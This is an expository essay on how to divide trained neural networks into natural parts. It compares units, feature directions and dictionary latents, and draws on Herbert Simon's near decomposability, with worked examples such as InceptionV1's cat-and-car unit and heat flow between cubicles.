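# Units and features as the natural parts of neural networks

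## Units, activations and directions in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It does this in steps called layers. Each layer consists of units, which most authors call neurons, and each unit does a small piece of arithmetic on the numbers that reach it. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The engineers who train a network can therefore look up every number in it without knowing how it distinguishes a cat from a car.

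Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by dividing it into parts and working out what each part does. Units are the obvious parts to try, but much of what a network represents seems to lie in patterns that span many units. Researchers disagree about whether units or these patterns make better parts, and whether either is a good choice.

### What a layer computes

A unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has one weight for each input and one further constant, the bias. It computes

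$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

and passes $z$ through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves the others alone. With weights 2 and −1 and no bias, the inputs (3, 1) give 5 and the unit outputs 5; the inputs (1, 3) give −1 and the unit outputs 0. The nonlinear step is what makes depth worth having. Without it every layer would take weighted sums of weighted sums, and a single layer could replace the whole stack.

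The activation vector of a layer, which lists the outputs of all its units, is $h = f(Wx + b)$, where row $i$ of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of unit $i$. Large language models contain layers of the same kind. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the relevant block as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The units are the entries of $\sigma(W_1h + b_1)$, and there are usually many more of them than there are entries in the input $h$.

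An activation vector with two entries is a point in a plane, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical. With 500 units the space has 500 axes and nobody can draw it, but the geometry carries over. A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of units: a list $d$ with one number per unit, here always scaled to length 1. To read a direction off an activation vector, take the dot product

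$$d \cdot h = d_1h_1 + \dots + d_nh_n,$$

which measures how far the vector extends along $d$. A single unit is the special case in which one entry of $d$ is 1 and the rest are 0.

Each unit's weighted sum is the dot product of its weights and the previous layer's activation vector. A unit can therefore respond to a direction that combines several earlier units as easily as to a single earlier unit, since only the weights differ.

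A basis is a set of directions, as many as there are units, that together serve as coordinates. The unit basis has one direction per unit. A change of basis describes the same points with different coordinates, like measuring along a street grid instead of north and east. If the new directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the change is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which preserves all lengths and angles.

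### Two properties in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, ignoring ReLU for now, and represents how strongly a cat face is present in an image ($p$) and how strongly the front of a car is present ($q$).

The simplest arrangement gives each property its own axis. Unit 1 outputs $p$, unit 2 outputs $q$, and $h = (p, q)$. Now rotate everything by 45 degrees. The cat face goes along one diagonal, $d_{\text{cat}} = (0.71, 0.71)$, and the car front along the other, $d_{\text{car}} = (-0.71, 0.71)$, where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt{2}$. The activation vector becomes

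$$h = p\,d_{\text{cat}} + q\,d_{\text{car}} = \big(0.71(p - q),\ 0.71(p + q)\big).$$

| The image contains | Stored along the axes (unit 1, unit 2) | Stored along the diagonals (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a cat face | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| a car front | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Storing the strengths along the diagonals loses no information. For example, an image with $p = 3$ and $q = 1$ gives $h = (1.41, 2.83)$. The dot product with $d_{\text{cat}}$ is 1 + 2 = 3, and with $d_{\text{car}}$ it is −1 + 2 = 1, which recovers both strengths exactly. The next layer can also compute the same sums as before if its weights are rotated by the same 45 degrees.

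The individual units, however, respond differently in the two cases. If the properties are stored along the axes, a researcher who studies unit 1 finds a cat-face detector. If they are stored along the diagonals, unit 2 rises equally for cats and for cars, while unit 1 rises for cats, falls for cars and stays at zero when both are equally present. Each unit then appears to mix cats and cars, although the layer still represents the same two distinct properties.

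ReLU affects the two arrangements differently because it acts on each unit separately. On the diagonals, a cat and a car both at strength 1 give (0, 1.41). A car alone at strength 2 gives (−1.41, 1.41), which ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so no later layer can tell the two images apart. This doesn't happen with storage along the axes, where the values are never negative and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Researchers call a basis that the architecture or training singles out in this way a privileged basis. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), argues that nonlinear functions often encourage properties to line up with units for this reason.

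### The cat-and-car unit

The two properties in the example come from one of those exceptions, unit 55 of layer mixed4e (4e:55) in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017) first presented this unit as a puzzle. The paper's method starts from random noise and alters the image step by step to raise the output of a chosen unit. An extra term in the objective favors differences among several such images, which shows whether the unit has more than one kind of trigger. The method produced cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55, whereas for a unit in a later layer it produced various sorts of ball, which are plainly one idea.

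Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the unit in *Zoom In* and listed its triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They think these triggers share no subtle visual property, such as a curve or sheen, because the optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

A unit that responds to several unrelated properties of the input is polysemantic. The definition by Barez and colleagues also requires that interventions on the unit's output affect the model's behaviour in connection with each of the concepts. Polysemantic units occur in language models as well as image classifiers. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found that units in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Such units make the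 connections between units hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

A unit may look mixed for several reasons. The layer may store clean properties along slanted directions, as in the two-unit example, or it may represent more properties than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap (superposition). Having too few units is enough to mix them, as two handmade networks in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) demonstrate. Both work on points in a plane and their four quadrants. One has four units in its first layer, which detect $x > 0$, $x < 0$, $y > 0$ and $y < 0$ separately. The other has only three, so its designers had to let the units encode mixtures of both coordinates. It is also possible that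 a unit's triggers seem unrelated only in terms of human categories. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, and a unit that detected such a concept would look polysemantic to a person. The list of triggers for unit 55 is not enough to decide between these explanations.

### What researchers mean by "feature"

What a unit or direction represents is usually called a "feature", but researchers use the term in several conflicting senses.

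Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which is anything that assigns one number to each image. In practice their features are directions, and often single units. Olah later criticized this definition as too broad because it admits any mixture, so a "car and cat detector" qualifies as well as a "car detector" does. He preferred to define features either as the independent pieces into which a representation can be decomposed, or as the things a network would ideally dedicate a unit to if it had enough units. Both definitions exclude mixtures, but they come close to defining features as the network's natural parts, whatever those turn out to be. This makes them awkward to use in an argument about what the natural parts are.

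Other authors define "feature" in terms of a tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) defines a feature as one entry of that dictionary. In work on circuits, which are graphs of the influences between parts of a network, a feature is a node. Olah and colleagues use units or directions as nodes, while the feature circuits in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) use dictionary entries. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional slice through the origin) as a feature and treating its meaning as an empirical question. The use of "unit" varies too, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies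 it to neurons, directions and dictionary entries.

From here on, "unit" means only a single element of a layer. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat face. If a single direction carries a feature, that direction is called a feature direction. An entry in a learned dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not correspond to a feature.

"Represents" has to mean more than that someone can decode the property from the activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model. A simple linear classifier can read each word's part of speech off BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT's performance as a language model hardly changed, so the model's computation may have made little use of that information.

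### Which parts, and who decides

Two questions need separate answers: which division of a network is best for analysing it, and whether the network itself or the analyst determines that.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) present reverse engineering as dividing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, then testing the descriptions. If a test fails, either the description or the division may be wrong. They doubt that units or whole layers are a network's natural parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and claims that an analysis built on wrong assumptions about the basic parts is doomed. That seems too strong for the two-unit layer, where anyone who looked at both units together could find the diagonals. But a layer with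 thousands of units has far too many candidate directions for anyone to find the right ones by looking.

As for who decides, *From Approximation to Emergence* draws a contrast that favours units in one respect. The architecture supplies the units, whereas the interpreter's own procedure produces the latents, so a graph of latents is a hypothesis about the computation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives the analyst's purposes a larger role. An analyst can slice the activations of an image network by position in the image, by type of detector, by single unit or into learned groups, and the best grouping depends on whether the aim is to describe what the network detected or what would change its output. (The learned groups there fit one image at a time and do not carry over to the next.)

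Olah compares the analyst of a neural network to someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program and has to work out which stretches of memory hold which variables. But a programmer put those variables there, and no one did the same for a trained network, so the comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions are much stronger within parts than between them, suggests one way a network could have parts without a programmer.

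The choice matters in practice because people use these explanations to predict what an intervention will do. For example, someone might want to delete the cat from the earlier image, where $p = 3$ and $q = 1$. With storage along the axes, setting unit 1 to zero leaves (0, 1), which removes the cat and doesn't change the car. With storage along the diagonals, the vector is (1.41, 2.83), and unit 2 looks like the one to remove because it is more active. Setting it to zero leaves (1.41, 0), which gives a cat reading of 1 instead of the intended 0 and changes the car reading from 1 to −1. Subtracting $3\,d_{\text{cat}}$ would have removed the cat and left the car at exactly 1.

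Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, observed something similar in networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks. One task required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required judging which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. They removed parts of the network, a method called ablation, and scored how selectively each removal damaged one task and spared the other. In networks with the nonlinear function tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, removing units scored 0.00 because the collateral damage outweighed the selective effect. Searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised the score only to 0.08. Removing subspaces after a rotation scored 0.37, and a more flexible linear change of basis raised this to 0.47. In networks with softplus, a smoothed relative of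 ReLU, removing units already scored 0.59, so units are not always the wrong choice. Saha and colleagues used the task answers to fit their rotations, so the result shows that a separating rotation exists, but not that an analyst without those answers would have found it.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, report that latents with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects on a model's output. They also report that steering with these latents, which means adding to or subtracting from the activations along a latent's direction, sometimes pushes the output the opposite way from the one intended.

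## Simon's test for parts: nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, developed a way to look for parts in systems that nobody designed. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system complex, roughly, if it has many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. Someone who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction may still be unable in practice to infer what the whole will do, so Simon thought a reductionist in principle could be a "pragmatic holist". Many complex systems are hierarchies in his sense, meaning that they consist of subsystems made of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level, with no chain of command required. Scientists partly choose which level to treat as the lowest. One biologist treats the cell as elementary, another a protein, and a third an amino acid residue.

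Simon explained why hierarchies are so common with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls to pieces whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly and ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses little work when interrupted. With a 1% chance of an interruption for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. He counted only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although a finished subassembly takes ten, and a fuller count gives about two thousand. Complex things with stable intermediate stages have had time to evolve, so most complex things in nature have such stages.

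The story is about where parts come from. Simon's method for finding parts is separate, and it applies to any system, whatever its history.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's main example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperatures vary widely. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

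Simon represented the building as a matrix whose entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The hypothetical building has three cubicles in room A, two in room B and three in room C. The coefficient is 100 for two cubicles separated by a partition inside a room, 1 or 2 for two that share a stretch of wall between rooms, and 0 for two with no common wall. If the rows and columns list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Simon called a matrix nearly decomposable if every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$.

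The blocks depend on the whole pattern of couplings. Cubicles A1 and A3 share no wall, so their coefficient is 0, while the coefficient between A1 and its neighbour B1 in the next room is 2. A1 and A3 still belong in the same block because both exchange heat strongly with A2. Comparing cubicles only two at a time would put A1 with the wrong neighbour.

According to Simon, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in aggregate. To predict the temperature of room A, for example, one needs the average temperature of room B but not the separate readings of its two thermometers. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) supplied the mathematics, showing that such a system amounts to a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with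 a single variable for each subsystem.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) states the result for a matrix of probabilities. The matrix could describe a token that hops at random between cubicles and rarely leaves its room. After a few hops, the token's likely position within the room no longer depends on the cubicle where it started. It takes many more hops for its likely position in the building to stop depending on the room where it started.

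### Four cubicles in a row

A smaller building makes the two time scales easy to calculate. Put four cubicles in a row, with 1 and 2 in one room and 3 and 4 in another, and let the couplings between neighbours be 100, 1 and 100. If all four have the same heat capacity, each temperature changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i).$$

Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 10, 16 and 4 degrees.

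| Time | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

By time 0.03, each room has settled close to its own starting average, 20 degrees in one and 10 in the other, and little heat has crossed the wall. The rooms come close to a common 15 degrees only around time 3.

Any set of temperatures in this row is a sum of four fixed patterns. One pattern, the same temperature everywhere, never changes. The other three fade exponentially, at rates of about 1, 200 and 201. The slow pattern is almost exactly a uniform difference between the two rooms, while the two fast ones are almost entirely differences within rooms. Temperatures therefore even out within each room about 200 times faster than across the building.

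The long-run property also holds here. If each room is represented only by its average temperature, the predicted rate at which the difference between the two averages fades is 1. The true rate is 0.995, so ignoring the cubicles produces an error of half a percent. Temperature differences within one room also have very little effect on the other room. If cubicles 3 and 4 had both started at 10 degrees instead of at 16 and 4, the temperatures in the first room at time 0.03 would have changed by about 0.01 degrees.

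A stronger coupling between the rooms makes these approximations worse.

| Coupling between rooms | True slowest rate | Slowest rate predicted from room averages | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 58.6 | 100 | 200 |

In the last row, the wall insulates no better than a partition, so the rooms are no longer distinct parts. The table shows no sharp point at which they stop being parts. While the coupling $\varepsilon$ is small, the error in the predicted rate is about $\varepsilon^2/200$. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out general relations of this kind, in which the accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between subsystems and on properties of the subsystems themselves.

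The analyst chooses how large an $\varepsilon$ to tolerate, and different choices can give different parts. In Simon's chemical example, covalent bonds have a strength of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. If $\varepsilon$ is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the parts are molecules. If it is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules joined by hydrogen bonds merge into larger parts.

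### Interaction instead of place

Simon's definition of a part depends on how strongly things interact, not on how close they are, although in the building the cubicles that interact strongly are also close together. Biologists find the organelles in a cell by their location, but Simon proposed finding the groups in a society by observing "who interacts with whom" instead of who lives near whom. The two methods usually agree in physics and biology, where strong interaction tends to require closeness. Simon mentioned nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions, since both allow strong and specific interactions over great distances.

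Place matters even less within a layer of an artificial network. The order of the units is arbitrary because swapping unit 3 with unit 400, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Layers do have a fixed order, but Sharkey and colleagues point to experiments that edit single layers as a sign that a layer is too coarse a part.

To use Simon's matrix, an analyst must already know what the system's elements are. In his example they are cubicles, and the analyst decides only how to group them. The elements of a neural network could be units or directions, and the matrix does not solve the harder problem of choosing between them.

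Even the four cubicles have this ambiguity. The four patterns of temperature are directions in a space with one axis per cubicle, and they don't interact, because each changes at its own rate regardless of the others. Judged only by how little they interact, they are better parts than the rooms. But a heater in cubicle 1 would change all four patterns at once, so the cubicles and rooms are more convenient for predicting the heater's first effects.

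### A layer that neither basis separates

The same conflict arises in a layer with two units and the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the unit basis the two coordinates interact strongly, since each unit adds 0.9 times the other coordinate to its own. Now use the sum direction (0.71, 0.71) and the difference direction (0.71, −0.71) as coordinates instead. The input (1, 1) is pure sum, and the weights turn it into (1.9, 1.9). The input (1, −1) is pure difference, and the weights turn it into (0.1, −0.1). In the new coordinates the matrix is therefore

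$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with no interaction between sum and difference.

ReLU, by contrast, acts on each unit separately, so it causes no interaction between units, but it does mix the sum and the difference. For example, it turns (1, −1), a pure difference, into (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The layer applies both the weights, which the sum and difference separate, and ReLU, which the units separate, so neither basis separates the whole layer.

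How much this matters depends on the inputs. If they come from an earlier ReLU layer, they are never negative, and these weights can't produce negative values from them. ReLU then changes nothing, so the sum and difference separate the whole layer. A bias of −2 on each unit would bring the mixing back for some inputs. The strength of the interaction therefore depends on both the network and the data, whereas Simon could determine it from the walls alone.

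A purely linear step passes the test too easily. Singular value decomposition makes any weight matrix diagonal by using one set of perpendicular directions for the inputs and another for the outputs. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any input, so noninteracting directions exist for each input. These directions generally change from one input to the next, so an analyst who wants parts that stay the same across inputs has to find one basis that works tolerably for all of them.

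Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find such a basis. They first drop the directions along which a layer's activations hardly vary, then work backwards from the output, layer by layer. For every input they compute a Jacobian, a table of how much a small change along each direction in one layer changes the activations along each direction in the next. They stack these tables into one matrix and apply singular value decomposition to it, which also exposes directions with no effect on the next layer. They call the resulting basis a guess at the best one for the whole dataset, since they have not proved that it always gives the fewest interactions.

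To test it, they deleted interactions, weakest first, until performance suffered, and compared the result with a basis made of the directions of greatest variance. In small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, their basis needed fewer interactions in every layer of all five networks. As few as 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The networks distinguished animals from vehicles almost entirely by a single direction in each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention gives the network part of the answer, so a gain isn't surprising, but it would not have helped if the direction had represented something other than this distinction.

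The method worked much less well on language models. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, removing 80% to 95% of the interactions raised the model's loss by 0.1 in both bases, an increase Bushnaq and colleagues consider fairly large. The new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. The remaining interactions were too dense to make sense of, and most of the directions were hard to interpret. The experiment doesn't show whether units would have done better or worse, because it compared the new basis only with directions of greatest variance. It also assumed that a layer has no more feature directions than dimensions, which may be false for language models.

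### What should count as interaction strength

The building has one kind of interaction, heat flow, but a neural network has several candidates, mainly weights, causal effects and joint activity. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that complex things often have more than one type of interaction and advises building the matrix from the type that bears on the problem.

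Weights are the easiest to obtain. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats units as the nodes of a graph and weights as the links, and divides the graph into groups so that little weight crosses between them. Pruning here means removing many of the weights during training. To test whether the groups are clearer than chance would produce, the paper compares each trained network with 320 copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more separable than all its shuffled copies, as were two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Only one in ten of the CIFAR-10 networks was, and half were less separable than all their shuffled copies.

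The later *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports a more consistent result for large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which were reliably more separable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Being more separable than a shuffled copy is a much weaker condition than Simon's. In his building, the couplings within rooms are at least 50 times stronger than those between rooms. The 2020 paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

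Weak weights between groups also don't guarantee separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), networks with a moderately high degree of separation in their connections could have almost no separation in what their parts did. Only very sparse connections ensured separate functions. One reason to expect this is that a weight's effect depends on the output it multiplies. A weight of 0.01 on a unit whose output is 200 contributes 2 to the next sum, while a weight of 1 on a unit that always outputs 0 contributes nothing.

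Measures of causal effect take the activations into account. An analyst can ablate one part and record how much another changes, or use derivatives, as in the Jacobian, to estimate the effect of a small change. The result may depend on the size of the change. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is −5, a small increase doesn't change its output, but an increase of 6 does.

One can also choose parts whose causal effects are sparse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training one sparse autoencoder on a block's input and another on its output, with an objective that favours pairs of dictionaries in which each input latent affects few output latents. Both dictionaries keep only the $k$ most active latents for each token (a word or piece of a word), so at most $k^2$ pairs can interact at a time in any network. Some of the sparsity therefore comes from the method. Attributing the rest to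 the network would require a comparison, for instance with an untrained network put through the same procedure.

Joint activity is the least direct measure of interaction. Units in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network have no connections to one another, so nothing like heat passes between them. If the activations of two such units rise and fall together, it is because the units respond to related things in the input. When two feature directions overlap, one feature shows up faintly in the reading of the other, which might count as another kind of weak interaction.

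These measures can divide the same network into different parts. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They grouped the 64 units in each hidden layer by similarity, using four measures, each with and without normalisation. The two upstream measures are based on whether units vary together and whether they are sensitive to the same pixels. The two downstream measures are based on how similarly units affect the network's outputs and whether one unit's effect on the error depends on another unit's activity. The last of these is perhaps the closest of the four to interaction in Simon's sense.

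Groupings based on upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did those based on downstream measures, but the two sets agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to agree. Untrained networks showed a similar disagreement, which training reduced slightly. The best grouping of units may therefore depend on the analyst's purpose, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggested. The networks were tiny and the task may have no modular solution, so the size of the disagreement might differ in larger models.

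A high modularity score can also be misleading. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the scores of these networks more than the other training methods did. Lange and colleagues traced the rise to redundant units, which had become near copies of the others in their group. Such groups raise the score but don't necessarily do separate jobs.

### Where the comparison with a building is weak

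The most serious difference is that a feedforward network has no long run. Ando and Simon's theorem describes a system that keeps running under the same rules, as when heat flows through the same walls until a building is the same temperature throughout. A classifier passes an image through each layer once, usually with different weights in each, and then stops. Recurrent networks are closer to Simon's case because they apply the same weights at every time step, but the theorem is about matrices and doesn't cover their nonlinear functions. We can still compare interactions within and between groups in a feedforward network, but the theorem no longer guarantees that groups will affect one another only through averages.

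The effects of weak links can also grow in a network, because weights can amplify differences, whereas heat flow only evens them out. Ten layers with the matrix $W$ above would multiply anything along the sum direction by $1.9^{10}$, or about 613, as long as ReLU left it unchanged. A leak of 0.01 into that direction would grow to about 6.

Some networks also have elements that interact with nearly everything. Simon met this problem in economics, where most industries depend strongly on only a few others but consumption is linked strongly to most of them. He modified his scheme to give consumption a special role. A comparable element in GPT-2 small is the variance of the activation vector's entries, which the layer normalisation step uses to rescale the whole vector. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this variance was connected to every direction before and after the step, while most of the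 other connections across the step were one to one. An analyst could treat the variance separately, as Simon did with consumption, but the model's attention and ordinary layers would still be densely connected.

Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that brain scientists should give up the assumption of near decomposability. He describes a scale, developed by Simon, William Wimsatt and others, that runs from systems that separate completely to integrated ones that don't separate at all, and says that decomposition does not apply where interactions are strong and nonlinear. He quotes the biologist Richard Levins on evolved systems, which can be divided in many ways, none of them obviously right, because their subsystems have developed together. This description seems to fit a trained network, whose layers all adjust to one another during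 training.

The two-unit layer only partly supports this objection. ReLU is nonlinear, yet it separates perfectly in the unit basis. Interactions between parts arise when the weights before or after it separate in a different basis. The strength of these interactions depends on the data, and some inputs produce none. So it isn't safe to assume that a nonlinear network has nearly independent parts, but a particular one still might.

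Simon said that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, although "far from rare" in nature. He attributed the difference to evolution through stable subassemblies. It isn't clear that training a neural network, which adjusts all the weights at once, involves anything equivalent. He also suggested that hierarchies may seem common because we fail to observe or understand complex systems without them. Interpretability research is open to the same bias, since the computations that researchers manage to explain may be the ones that separate well.

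## Parts found by analysis and parts used in construction

Simon's essay contains two ideas of what a part is. On a constructionist view, a part is something from which the system was built or could be rebuilt, like the subassemblies Hora uses to make watches. On an analytic view, a part is whatever the best decomposition of the finished system yields. The rooms of Simon's building are parts in this second sense because little heat crosses the walls between them, so someone with enough thermometers could find the rooms without seeing the builder's plans.

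The parts found by analysis are often the parts used in construction. A repairer who takes apart one of Hora's watches will find the subassemblies Hora built it from. But cutting up a cake doesn't separate out the flour and eggs the baker used.

The two kinds of parts can also differ in a trained network. Engineers lay out the units in advance, so the network is certainly built from units, but training determines what each unit responds to. For example, the construction explains why a layer has 500 units, but not why one of them responds to both cats and cars.

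### Why knowing the laws is not enough

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that taking a system apart and building it up are different achievements. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few simple laws, but denied that this implies a "constructionist" hypothesis that someone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe.

One of his examples is ammonia, which chemists draw as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The laws of physics are the same for both sides of the hydrogen triangle, and the nitrogen tunnels through it and back about 30 billion times a second. The molecule's stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar but heavier molecule, inverts a tenth as often, and nobody has measured phosphorus trifluoride inverting at all. A sugar molecule, with about 40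 atoms, keeps its handedness permanently. So a large molecule can have a lopsided structure even though the laws of physics are symmetrical, and chemists need the concept of that structure to explain what the molecule does.

Anderson challenged his readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramidal structure as an intermediate step. He also noted that physicists knew every law relevant to superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it. He thought that each level of complexity requires new concepts, and that analysis is often fruitful where synthesis is nearly impossible. This view goes further than that of Simon's "pragmatic holist", who only doubts that anyone can work out the behaviour of the whole in practice.

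Part of the difficulty Anderson described disappears in neural networks. Physicists can't solve the equations for very many interacting particles, but a computer can carry out the arithmetic of every unit in a network and get the right output each time. The arithmetic doesn't include the concept of a cat face, which is the equivalent of the pyramid, and someone who has only the arithmetic may not know that the concept would help. Using the training procedure and the data to predict which features a network will develop is harder still. That task is much closer to what Anderson meant by reconstruction, and a list of the units isn't enough to do it.

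### When a whole is more than a sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a property of a system aggregative if it does not depend on how the system's parts are organised. Such a property meets four conditions. It stays the same when similar parts are swapped in or the existing ones are rearranged. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount. Taking the system apart and reassembling it leaves the property unchanged. The parts do not interact in ways that strengthen or weaken it. The mass of a heap of sand meets all four conditions, but few interesting properties do.

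A unit's weighted sum is an aggregate of its inputs' contributions, but its output may not be. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −3. Their sum is 1 in either order, and a further input would only raise or lower it. ReLU turns this sum into an output of 1, but if each contribution passed through ReLU alone, the outputs would be 4 and 0, which add up to 4. The results differ because one input inhibits the other when the contributions are summed first. If the contributions were 4 and 3, the output would be 7 either way, so whether the unit behaves like an aggregate depends on the inputs it receives.

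Wimsatt also doubted that evolved systems have a single correct set of parts. He compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity gives much the same boundaries. Dividing the fly into organs, cell types, regions of development or biochemical pathways gives boundaries that cut across one another, and a biologist may need several of these divisions at once. The small networks that Lange and colleagues studied look more like the fly, because grouping units by what drives them produced different groups from grouping them by what they affect. If this holds for larger networks, it may be a mistake to demand one best decomposition, although some decompositions could still be useless.

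William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists discover mechanisms and described the usual approach. Researchers first assume that a system's overall activity results from several simpler activities (decomposition), then try to assign each activity to a component (localization). Both are working assumptions and often fail at first. Biochemists once credited a single enzyme, zymase, with all of alcoholic fermentation. This was wrong but helped guide their search, and later work replaced zymase with a chain of reactions involving many enzymes.

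Bechtel and Richardson considered connectionist networks, as neural networks were then called, a hard case for this strategy. Each unit does something simple, but in many such networks that isn't a recognisable step in the task. The network's ability comes from how the units are connected, so a researcher can list the components and still have no subtask to assign to any of them. Researchers can check this claim about the units' functions one network at a time.

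### The reconstruction test

A natural requirement for any proposed set of parts is that the parts and their interactions be enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. Units meet this requirement exactly, because copying every unit with its weights, bias and connections produces a network that gives the same output for every input.

Passing in this way means very little. Someone can copy the network without knowing what it does, and a network with random weights passes equally well. The individual multiplications and additions inside each unit also pass, though nobody proposes them as the natural parts of a network.

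Exactness doesn't even favour units over directions. Take a layer $h = f(Wx + b)$ and describe its activations in rotated coordinates, $g = Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation matrix. The layer becomes

$$g = Q\,f(Wx + b),$$

and the next layer, as in the cat-and-car example, can compute the same sums as before if its weights $V$ change to $VQ^{\top}$. The rotated description rebuilds the network perfectly for every possible rotation. The price is that each new coordinate may depend on the nonlinear outputs of many units. Exact reconstruction therefore can't decide between bases. It has to go together with some demand for simplicity, such as few interactions between the parts or an explanation much shorter than the list of weights.

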